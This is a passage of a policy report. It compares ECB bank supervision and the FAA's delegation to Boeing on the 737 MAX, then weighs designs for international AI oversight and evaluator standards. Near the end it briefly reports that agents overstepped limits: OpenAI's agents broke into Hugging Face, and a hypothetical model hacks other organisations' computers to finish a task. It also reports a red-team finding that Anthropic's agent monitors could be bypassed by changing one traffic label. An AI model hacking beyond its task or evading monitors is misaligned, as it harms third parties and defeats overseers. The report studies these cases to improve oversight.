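Separate inspection teams visit banks to check that the banks' reporting is reliable, which is the nearest equivalent to independent verification. According to the ECB (2026), inspections and investigations of banks' internal risk models led to almost 63% of the corrective measures it gave banks in 2025.

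### What the auditors found in 2016

In March 2016 the joint teams had 846 full-time posts from national authorities and 455 from the ECB, so national staff made up 65% of the total. The ECB had wanted three national posts for each of its own, an informal benchmark that would have meant 1,209 national posts at the start.

National authorities offered 1,005 posts in 2013, but the agreed figure had fallen to 834 by June 2014. The ECB said the first count had wrongly included staff with other jobs. By January 2015 the authorities were providing 801. When the ECB raised the shortfall, some members of the supervisory board replied that they had never made a commitment and had only answered surveys accurately. The ECB asked 12 authorities for more staff, but seven still fell short of its expectations.

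The ECB also had little say over which staff the national authorities sent. It could reject a nominee, but none of the 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire could remember a rejection, and the ECB had no procedure for judging nominees' qualifications. National team members reported to the ECB coordinator on the team's work, but their own authorities appraised them. Only a third of the authorities that replied used the ECB's feedback in those appraisals. The auditors worried that staff would put national work first. The ECB objected to their phrase "conflicting reporting lines" and said the lines were merely parallel.

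One aim of the joint teams was to mix supervisors from different countries. Yet in most of the teams for the very largest banks, at least 70% of the staff came from the bank's home country. Of the 123 coordinators, 18 came from their bank's home country, although the ECB's guide said that coordinators generally shouldn't.

The ECB's role in inspections was smaller still. It led 29 of the 235 inspections carried out in 2015 up to October, or 12%, and supplied 8% of the inspectors. In most cases, the leader came from an authority that already supervised the bank at home or in a host country. The leader could refuse ECB requests to change the substance of the report. That rule protects inspectors from pressure, but it meant that the ECB often couldn't change the findings about a bank, even though it made the final decision on what to do about that bank.

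The European Court of Auditors called the ECB's involvement in inspections "surprisingly low", and the ECB accepted a recommendation to strengthen it substantially. But the auditors could say little about the quality of the inspections because the ECB had refused to give them inspection reports and files on individual banks, arguing that these were outside the auditors' mandate. They could examine who did the work and how experienced the inspectors were, but they couldn't check for problems that a national team had missed or played down.

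### Later audits

A 2018 audit of how the ECB handles failing banks was more favourable. Financial Institutions News (2018) reports that the auditors found the ECB had satisfactory resources for supervising banks in crisis but needed to get better at moving staff to the most urgent cases.

The ECB's dependence on national inspectors had not shrunk by 2023. In its comments on another audit, the ECB (2023) said it supplied about 7% of the staff for on-site work, compared with 8% in 2015, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. In 2021 it couldn't find staff for 10% of one group of priority investigations and 26% of another. It added 43 permanent posts in 2023 so that its own employees could do inspection work it had been buying from consultants. Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023) reports that nine of 22 national supervisors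 weren't providing enough people for the joint teams.

The auditors' main complaint in 2023, however, was about the ECB's own decisions. The European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* found that the ECB generally assessed banks' credit risks well. But the ECB consistently set capital requirements for the riskiest banks at the bottom of its own range, and it often failed to take tougher measures when problems persisted. The ECB defended its gradual approach by pointing out that bad loans had fallen by 48% between early 2017 and late 2020. The auditors agreed that the ECB had contributed to the decline, along with other factors.

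In the 2023 sample, the ECB mostly seems to have known which banks were risky and then been too lenient with them. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that national staff hide problems from the central body. More ECB inspectors might help in other ways, but they wouldn't fix the leniency.

### Whose job is it? The L-Bank judgment

In January 2015, the ECB classified L-Bank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, as significant. L-Bank's assets were above the €30 billion threshold, but it argued that its business was so low-risk that national supervision would be enough. The law allowed exceptions in "particular circumstances".

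L-Bank lost in 2017 and lost its appeal in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019). According to White & Case's *How to challenge the ECB* (2019), the courts held that the exception applies only if national authorities would serve the system's goals better than the ECB, so it wasn't enough for L-Bank to show that German supervisors would do the job well.

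Leiden Law Blog's *Berlusconi v Bank of Italy* explains that the court in the 2017 L-Bank ruling read EU law as giving the ECB the whole competence for bank supervision, part of which national authorities carry out in a decentralised way. On that reading, a German official who supervises a small savings bank is doing the ECB's job.

In a related case, the Bank of Italy did the preparatory work for a decision on whether an investor could acquire a large stake in a bank, and the ECB made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) ruled that only EU courts could review the Bank of Italy's work, because the decision was the ECB's alone. Anyone who thinks a national authority made a mistake in such a case therefore has to challenge the ECB's decision.

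Not everyone accepts this reading. The legal scholar Tobias Tröger criticised the 2017 ruling, according to SAFE's *The judgement in the case of L-Bank is unsatisfactory*. Germany's constitutional court upheld the system in July 2019, but on the grounds that national authorities had kept their own powers over smaller banks. Governments can also change the law, and Andersen's *L-Bank Subject to ECB Supervision* noted that an amendment already under way would probably soon end the ECB's direct supervision of the bank.

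The judgment settled who was in charge under EU law, but it didn't give the ECB more inspectors. Four years later, national authorities and outside consultants still did nearly all the on-site work.

### How Boeing's employees act for the FAA

Aircraft certification involves a more uncomfortable kind of delegation, because the delegates work for the company whose product they are checking.

A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for each new aircraft design. It submits certification plans, each explaining how it will show that one part of the aircraft meets the safety rules. The FAA then decides which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a company can run a unit of its own employees who review tests and analyses and make these findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises the unit, can withdraw the delegation at any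 time, and still issues the design certificate. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. The unit's members represent the FAA when they make a finding, but Boeing pays and manages them.

The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) published a timeline of the FAA's delegation for the 737 MAX. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans (32%). By November 2016, a few months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

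The increase in delegation was partly by design. The FAA normally keeps the riskier or less familiar items and hands over more as it becomes comfortable with a project. Plans also vary in importance, so delegating 87% of them doesn't necessarily mean delegating 87% of the safety questions. But the method depends on the FAA knowing early which parts of the aircraft are risky.

### Two lines in 482 slides

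The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the aircraft's nose without any action by the pilots. MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, and both crashed. The crashes killed 346 people (Negroni, 2020, *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*).

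At a technical meeting in May 2012, Boeing showed FAA officials 482 slides, with two lines of text about the MCAS software, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented MCAS as a minor modification. It later made the software much more powerful but didn't submit certification documents to the FAA about the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

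The FAA concentrated on parts it considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear. It approved the software without clearly understanding how it worked, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. In a second report in February 2021, the Inspector General described a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) says this misunderstanding resulted from limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes.

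AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* notes that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing* (2020) shows that two leading Republicans on the House transportation committee had said the same in 2020, adding that the FAA and Boeing needed to re-evaluate some of their assumptions. That they followed the process is a fair defence of individual officials, but it makes the process look worse. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* reports that one of the Inspector General's main findings was that the process couldn't properly assess new systems on updated versions of old aircraft.

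It's hard to say whether the FAA would have caught the problem if it had delegated less. Keeping all 91 plans wouldn't have given it documents that Boeing never submitted, but FAA engineers who worked through more of the safety analysis themselves might have asked what the software could do. The Inspector General's findings support the narrower conclusion that the FAA understood too little about MCAS to judge how much attention it needed.

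Separate evidence indicates that Boeing's delegates weren't independent of their employer. The FAA and Boeing identified concerns about undue pressure on members of the unit at several Boeing sites, and the FAA took formal action against the company in November 2018, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020). The DOT Office of Inspector General says such problems weren't specific to the MAX but may have affected its certification. They therefore show that the conflict of interest was real, but they don't establish that it caused the crashes.

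### What Congress changed

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The main changes were:

- The FAA must approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit, and it assigns its own advisers to them.
- Supervisors at the company may not interfere with the members' work for the FAA, and can face penalties if they do.
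- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to them.

The last two changes most directly address what went wrong with MCAS. They require the FAA to learn certain things before it delegates findings, but they don't reduce the number it can eventually delegate.

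It is less clear how well the reforms have worked. Two months after the law passed, the Inspector General said in a report that it was "not clear" that the FAA's oversight could identify future safety concerns in Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations. An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit, leaving fewer opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay.

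The FAA has also taken back delegated work. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each newly built MAX needs before delivery, and began issuing the certificates itself. It returned part of this work to Boeing in September 2025.

### Could the regulators have managed without delegation?

The FAA probably could not end delegation, at least not soon. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Elwell was defending the FAA's own system, but even a much lower estimate would mean recruiting thousands of aircraft engineers, many of whom work for manufacturers. Once they left those jobs, they would begin to lose touch with new technology.

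The ECB had a similar problem. It set up the new system in less than 13 months, and national authorities already employed people who knew the banks, languages and national laws. Even with their help, the ECB estimated in 2015 that it had only about 60% of its American counterparts' capacity per bank for day-to-day supervision.

American aviation also had an excellent safety record under delegation. US airlines went more than nine years, from February 2009 to April 2018, without a passenger dying in an accident. This is good evidence that aircraft can be very safe even when the regulator delegates heavily. It doesn't show that delegation made flying safer, because pilot training, air traffic control and engines improved too. The record leaves out both MAX crashes, because Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines were flying the planes.

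### Comparing the two regulators

| | ECB and the largest banks | ECB and smaller banks | FAA and Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has final authority? | The ECB | The national authority, unless the ECB takes over | The FAA |
| Which supervisor or delegate has the most direct knowledge? | Joint teams and inspectors, most of them national staff | The national authority | Boeing's employees |
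| Can the central body take the work back? | Yes in law, but it lacks the staff | Yes, one bank at a time | Yes, but it lacks the staff to take back everything |
| Whom do the delegates answer to? | The ECB for the team's work, their own authority for appraisals | Their own authority, under ECB oversight | The FAA for their findings, Boeing for pay and promotion |

The ECB and the FAA both had final authority, so it does little to explain why their outcomes differed. The power to take work back doesn't explain much either. Both could reclaim a particular task, but neither could reclaim most tasks at once, so neither could replace the organizations it had delegated to.

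The two systems differed more in who employed the delegates. A national bank supervisor may want to protect its country's banks, but it doesn't sell their loans, whereas Boeing earned money from the aircraft its employees were checking. The ECB's coordinators also work alongside the national staff in each team, so they have a better chance of noticing what those staff leave out.

These differences could explain why one arrangement failed so badly and the other hasn't, but two cases aren't enough to establish that. The MAX is also well known because it crashed, while the FAA delegated findings on many other aircraft that didn't crash. A supervisor's mistake about a bank can stay hidden until the next financial crisis.

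National AI institutes are more like the bank supervisors, because they don't sell the models they test. A developer's own testers are more like Boeing's unit. Auditors hired by a developer, including any that SAFA might accredit, also resemble that unit to some extent. The MAX is therefore a closer comparison for the EU's AI Office, which relies mainly on developers' reports, than for the Network. The AI Office can demand documents about a model, but it has to know what to ask for. The FAA could have asked Boeing for more about MCAS in 2012, but it had little reason to after seeing two lines about a minor modification.

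## Should there be a central agency, certification of countries or a network?

No international AI body has final authority like the ECB's over large banks or the FAA's over aircraft designs. Researchers have proposed three main designs for a body that would do more than the Network does now. A central agency would inspect companies and data centres. A certification body would check countries' regulatory systems and leave national regulators to oversee the companies. A stronger network would have national institutes continue to do the testing but make their results comparable.

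| | Central agency | Certification of countries | Network of institutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests models? | National institutes at first, perhaps the agency's own auditors later | Each country's regulator, or testers it approves | National institutes, using common methods |
| Who can demand access? | National regulators for models, the agency for data centres if members agree | National regulators for models, presumably the certifier for regulators' records | Only governments with a law that requires it |
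| What remains with members? | Licensing, most testing and control of chip exports | All direct regulation of companies | Everything except the common standards |
| Who decides on release? | National regulators | National regulators or developers, depending on national law | National regulators or developers, depending on national law |

The last row surprised few of the designers, because no government seems likely to let an international body decide whether its companies can sell a product. The designs differ more in what the body could find out for itself.

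### An agency that inspects data centres

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Like the IAEA, it would write safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies follow them, promote research, and share the technology's benefits. These benefits would give countries without their own AI developers a reason to join.

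Belfield wrote the plan in September 2024, shortly before the Network's launch, and divided it into five phases:

1. National institutes evaluate the next generation of models.
2. The institutes set up ways to share data and test models together.
3. Governments use international AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and standards, perhaps with help from a permanent secretariat.
4. The agency starts to monitor compliance, partly by comparing what companies publish with what independent testers find.
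5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The first two phases have partly happened, through UK AISI's tests of unreleased models and the Network's joint exercises. Under the proposal, national regulators would gain the power to authorise high-risk models, or to require more tests and safeguards first. The agency would check that these national systems were working but wouldn't decide which models could be released.

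Unlike the other designs, this one includes a penalty. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency hadn't found compliant. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. The agreement would also need few participants, since the main producers are the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield estimates that the restricted chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so most of the electronics trade could continue.

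The penalty would be weakest against the US, which is one of those producers and home to most of the leading developers. Governments would also have to impose it themselves. They could overlook a bad report about an ally or press the agency to approve a country that wanted to buy a lot of chips.

The agency could also stall at the fourth phase. Belfield says the easiest form of monitoring is to check that companies have published the safety policies they promised, which national regulators can do without an international agency. Inspections would add more, but Belfield would limit them to the largest data centres and perhaps randomly chosen chips, to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Companies would probably insist on limits like these. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing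 trade secrets.

An international agency that inspected only chips could approve every chip in a data centre without learning whether the model trained there would help someone attack a power grid. The agency would still do something national institutes can't, because no country can credibly inspect its own data centres on its rivals' behalf. But it would depend on those institutes for everything it knew about the models.

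Belfield replies to such doubts by pointing to the IAEA's slow start. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments didn't agree on its model inspection agreement until about thirteen years after its founding. Belfield also expects countries with strict rules to want inspections elsewhere, so that laxer countries can't undercut them. This is a good reply to the view that a weak agency must stay weak, but it's less reassuring about timing, because thirteen years is longer than GPT models have existed.

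China is another difficulty. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, given the rivalry between the two countries, China's objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. According to Fortune (2026), many people believe that a pause in AI development would give China an advantage, and some experts therefore favour an agreement like nuclear arms control, with verification on both sides. An agency without China couldn't verify what both sides were doing.

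### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organisation that would monitor and certify countries and other jurisdictions with their own regulators. Belfield compares it with the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force. The aviation body audits how well governments oversee aviation, and the Financial Action Task Force publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Belfield thinks this design differs from a central agency in degree, because an agency would also look at national systems.

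The best argument for certification is that the certifier could be small and could judge a regulator without holding anything dangerous, such as a model's weights or a recipe for anthrax. Countries could also keep different systems as long as each met the standard. That might appeal to Japan, whose prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed in November that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

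A certifier could also ask about an institute's independence, including whether it is free to publish a bad result about its own country's leading model and who can dismiss its director. Other institutes may be reluctant to ask these questions because they want to stay on good terms with it.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives some idea of what a certifier might find. The study, led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, used 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most countries did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

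The study used public information, and the World Internet Conference warns against treating it as a ranking or a judgement of any country. A certifier would need more than public documents, because it could learn from them that a country has an AI institute but not whether that institute would recognise a dangerous model.

Certification could fail even if the certifier read every internal file. The FAA and Boeing followed the established process when they certified the 737 MAX, so an auditor who checked only for compliance might well have approved. Catching the problem would have required examining some of the safety findings themselves. Similarly, an AI certifier would have to repeat some model tests, and would then need the computers, testers and access that this design was supposed to make unnecessary.

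Supporters could reply that the certifier doesn't have to run those tests if its standard requires someone else to. For example, a country might keep its certificate only if its regulator had outsiders repeat a fifth of its important tests and published any disagreements. That seems a good compromise, although the certifier would still need enough expertise to recognise a sham.

It would also need members willing to act when a country failed. They could refuse to import that country's AI products. This might worry American developers more than a chip ban, because they want foreign customers. But those customers would lose access to the best models, and their governments might decide that the American system was good enough.

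### A network with common standards

Konstantinos Komaitis prefers building up many testers and connecting them. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) argues that the internet grew without a single organisation in charge. One group develops technical standards, regional registries allocate the numbers that identify networks, and another organisation coordinates domain names.

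The closest parallel comes from internet security. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was badly coordinated. A new centre in the US began to coordinate responses to such incidents, but it didn't become a world authority. Countries and companies set up their own response teams, and in 1990 some of these teams founded a forum to share information across borders.

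Komaitis wants national and regional institutes to test AI models for the places where people will use them. Local testers may notice problems that distant ones miss, as Kenya's Safaricom task showed. The institutes would need "controlled model access", safe ways to share sensitive information, and common standards for testing, security and reporting. They would also need accreditation to show that they could handle advanced models securely.

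A network of national institutes is the cheapest of the three designs to start, because the institutes already exist. It also avoids relying on one organisation's judgement. If a central agency misread a test, every country might repeat its mistake. In a network, a good institute elsewhere could challenge a mistake made by the institute in London.

The internet comparison is weakest on access. A university's security team can examine the university's network whenever it wants, but an AI institute usually needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. Without that permission, even twenty excellent institutes would know less about a new model than one mediocre institute that had it. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, but the plan for controlled access doesn't cover what happens when a company or its government refuses.

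Accreditation would also reintroduce a small central body, because a single accreditor would be much simpler than ten members assessing each other. But that accreditor could then decide which institutes got access to the most capable models, so its members would care a lot about who ran it.

The World Internet Conference proposes that institutes move gradually to mutual recognition after a period of joint testing. Its report also calls for coordinated verification, so that others can check and compare countries' safety commitments over time.

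Britain and Canada have taken an early step towards mutual recognition. Their October 2026 agreement, described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), commits them to work on compatible standards that would allow "recognition" of good AI security practices. The two governments also plan regular exchanges on evaluation methods and will explore coordinated evaluations. This is still well short of mutual recognition of test results, because neither government has promised to accept the other's findings about a model.

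### One model, built, tested and used in three countries

Suppose an American company has trained a new model, and a Kenyan phone company wants to use it for customer service. Six weeks before release, UK AISI finds that the model sometimes breaks into other organisations' computers to finish a task. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic and wants to launch on schedule.

With a central agency, inspectors might already have confirmed that the company declared its training run and used the chips it claimed to. An American regulator would consider the British result and decide whether to allow the release. If the regulator allowed it, the agency could report that the US had broken the agreed standards, but threatening to withhold chips would have little effect. Kenya would get a warning from someone other than the developer or a single foreign government.

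Under certification, the international body would have assessed the American regulator, perhaps a year or two earlier, and would not examine this model itself. If the standard required regulators to answer serious findings from abroad, the US would have to respond to Britain's finding or risk losing its certificate. Otherwise it could ignore the finding. Kenya could save money by trusting the certificate, but it would learn nothing about how the model behaves in Swahili.

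In a network, UK AISI would share its result in a common format. If the developer gave Kenya's institute access, it could run related tests in Swahili and then warn the phone company. Kenya could also ban the model at home if its law allowed it, but it couldn't stop the American launch. A working network would still probably serve Kenya best, because it's the only design in which someone tests the model for Kenyan users.

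If the White House asks the developer to withhold the model from foreign testers, as it reportedly did in September, UK AISI has no finding to share, and the network can't help Kenya until the model is public. A central agency would know that a large training run had happened, but not what the model could do. A certifier could count this against the US, but only if governments had agreed in advance that certified countries must give foreign institutes access.

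The designs would therefore work better together. A network could do the testing, and certification could make access for foreign testers a condition of good standing. This would need a small central staff, but no inspectors in data centres at first. Belfield's first two phases are also effectively a network, so building a network wouldn't rule out a central agency later.

All three designs also assume that the country where the model was built has a regulator with published rules, because an international body can't check whether a government follows its own procedure if it doesn't have one. In July, however, Fortune described the Trump administration as restricting and selectively releasing advanced models "with few rules or transparency".

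### What governments have agreed to

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the UN. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed by then. Three weeks later, Komaitis put the number at more than 30 countries.

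France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the countries.

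The table separates what signatories called for or promised from what they left for later study. Its account of the Paris Call is based on ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

| Statement | Called for or promised | To explore or study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland and Norway's call, September | Mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation with enough access, common standards, shared reports of serious incidents | An international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |
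| Paris Call, November | A common framework for evaluating and managing risks, a public repository of non-sensitive results in standard formats, better early warnings | A specific mechanism for international cooperation |

Neither statement is binding. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the September call creates no UN agency or global testing regime and sets no capability thresholds. The call for "mandatory" testing is also weaker than it sounds, because it appears in a list of things that companies should put in their own safety protocols. The signatories didn't promise to pass laws requiring anyone to test a model, although some, including Australia and the EU, are writing or enforcing such laws.

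The September wording would fit any of the three designs, although Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A body could "enable verification" by sending inspectors, certifying the people who do the checking, or just publishing methods for national institutes to use. This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but it also means that a signature doesn't indicate which kind of body a government wants.

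The Paris Call is more practical and, unlike the September statement, includes companies. Developers promised to publish their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments plan to set up secure channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

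A public repository could be very useful. If UK AISI and a Canadian tester published results for the same model there in the same format, outsiders could see where they disagreed. Its usefulness would depend heavily on who decided which results were too sensitive to publish, because these would often include the most important findings about hacking or biological weapons.

The French government's announcement also has no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that there was nothing wrong with the statement, but it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up. He may be too pessimistic about the repository, which companies and institutes could start without a regulator, but he seems right about access, because a developer can break a voluntary promise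 without paying a fine.

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed Finland and Norway's initiative and urged UN members to explore the proposed institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that on 23 November he called for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He can't compel them to meet that deadline.

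### Britain, the United States and China

The three governments that would matter most to a new body signed neither statement. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham still joined the Paris meeting remotely, and the US sent its Treasury secretary, ABC Color reports.

Britain wants an agreement and would like to lead the negotiations. Burnham said in September that he hoped to broker a global deal during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The G20 includes the US and China, so an agreement there could cover nearly all the leading developers. In November Burnham offered the expertise of UK AISI. A network would suit Britain, because UK AISI already coordinates the existing network and has more experience than most other institutes.

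On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). This makes a strong central agency very unlikely while he is in office, since the chip penalty in Belfield's plan depends on American cooperation. But the US is still a member of the Network, so it seems to object more to an authority above governments than to shared work on methods.

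China's absence is harder to interpret. According to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*, China signed a declaration at an earlier Paris summit in February 2025 that called for a "global dialogue" and closer coordination of AI governance, while the US and Britain did not sign. China evidently doesn't object to every international text on AI. Chinese researchers' work on coordinated verification for the World Internet Conference is a hopeful sign, but the conference says its report doesn't represent any country's position.

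Canada may be considering something closer to a network. Prime Minister Mark Carney has discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders, Karadeglija reports. Carney used to chair the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators without replacing them, and the similar name may mean the new board would work the same way. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic laws and research funding.

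### Where would the national institutes fit?

Neither statement specifies how a new body would relate to national institutes. The September signatories wanted UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms", but didn't name the Network or give the institutes a role. They also didn't say whether the proposed institution would accredit the institutes, repeat their tests or only collect their reports.

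The Paris Call goes a little further, because its signatories want their evaluation framework to draw on the Network's work. Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, and possibly a third, Japan, signed it. The signatories can use the Network's published guide without permission, but they can't give the Network new tasks unless the other members agree. ABC Color's account doesn't specify who would run the repository or whether the cooperation mechanism would be part of the Network, replace it or oversee it.

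Guterres has mentioned a smaller role for the institutes. He encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had just published a brief on the loss of human control. The panel could use their evidence without taking over any testing. But a body that verified governments' claims would have to check the institutes, among others, while relying on them as its main source of expertise.

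## Which rules would keep a shared body's judgement its own?

A body that checks national institutes will probably have to rely on those institutes for expertise, whichever design governments choose. Several groups have proposed operating rules that could protect its judgement, but they wrote most of them for joint tests or private evaluators, so a shared body would have to adapt them. The proposals are fairly detailed on access, money and publication. They offer much less guidance on borrowed staff or on governments that cut off access, and the best precedents for those problems come from nuclear inspection, bank supervision and aircraft certification.

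### What each participant should control

Adan and colleagues drew a set of conditions from their findings about the Network's joint tests. They then applied these conditions to Kenya's institute, which wrote ten tasks for the agentic exercise but has no recorded model runs in it.

| Condition | Kenya in the agentic exercise |
| --- | --- |
| Each participant leads at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote fraud tasks but didn't lead a strand or set the scoring |
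| Each participant gets model access and computing power directly, and not only through the lead's platform | Not met |
| Written, multi-year terms state how long access lasts and how to renew it | Not shown in the public record |
| Tasks reflect local risks, and someone checks the automated scorers in each language | Partly met: the tasks were local, but the scorers did badly in Kiswahili |
| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build | Partly met: Kenyan staff are co-authors, but have no documented right to rerun or reuse the work |

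Letting each member lead a strand guards against a narrowing agenda, because a member can add an awkward subject without waiting for everyone to agree. But ten leaders could produce ten different scoring methods, which the Network exists partly to prevent. The rule could also fail unnoticed if the strongest members kept the important strands and left the rest to others.

Direct access guards against dependence on a host, and the best evidence for this comes from inside a company. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws found. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so changing a single setting let an agent's traffic bypass them. Someone who only scored transcripts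 selected by Anthropic would probably have missed this.

Direct access needn't be expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end chips for a study of speech recognition. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on one consumer graphics card. However, the African hospitals that supplied the scans neither designed the study nor analysed the results. Tests of large AI agents cost far more, but if the model is closed, direct access may require only an account with the developer and money to use it.

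Multi-year terms would let an institute test successive models without starting again each time. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no computing power of its own according to the public record. Written terms give the developer or host less flexibility, and they fail if a government forbids the developer to honour them.

Checking automated scorers in each language protects a shared body from its members' blind spots. The check requires fluent reviewers who score answers without seeing the automated score. A right to reuse members' data and tools helps when a strong member leaves, because the others can keep using what it built. The main risk of sharing these materials is that test questions leak.

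### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an independent third-party evaluation. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR's staff contributed to it. The standard covers four areas:

- **Access:** evaluators can at least put any query they like to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- **Resources:** they have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time, which often means at least 20 working days.
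- **Analytic autonomy:** they decide what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results.
- **Transparency:** they disclose how they did the work.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to step aside if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company.

A shared body could apply AEF-1 to every report its members submit. It could still accept a report that fell short, as long as the first page explained how. This would help keep the body from accepting members' results too easily. The burden would be small, with some paperwork for evaluators and some embarrassment for members.

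But the standard applies to one evaluation at a time. An institute could meet every condition this year and lose its access next year, so Adan and colleagues add conditions on renewal and control. They also note that most of the organisations that drafted AEF-1 already had the necessary infrastructure. They could apply the standard to eight African projects, none of which documents all the minimum conditions, though they acknowledge that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

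Even METR has accepted less than AEF-1's minimum. In July and August 2026, it and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI first planned for two days on site and later allowed six, but the investigators couldn't query the model involved. If they had refused these terms, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors may also soften their conclusions because they need the developer's cooperation to test its next model. A voluntary standard can't remove that pressure, but it does make it easier to see when assessors have accepted less than the minimum.

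### Supporting a developer and auditing it

A third rule is that an organisation shouldn't provide services to developers and later audit them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts on estimating the risks of AI systems considered this obvious. The rule would keep a shared body from spending its time on members' own needs and then having to judge work it had helped with.

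*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule, drawing on accounting law. Licensed AI evaluators would be barred from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

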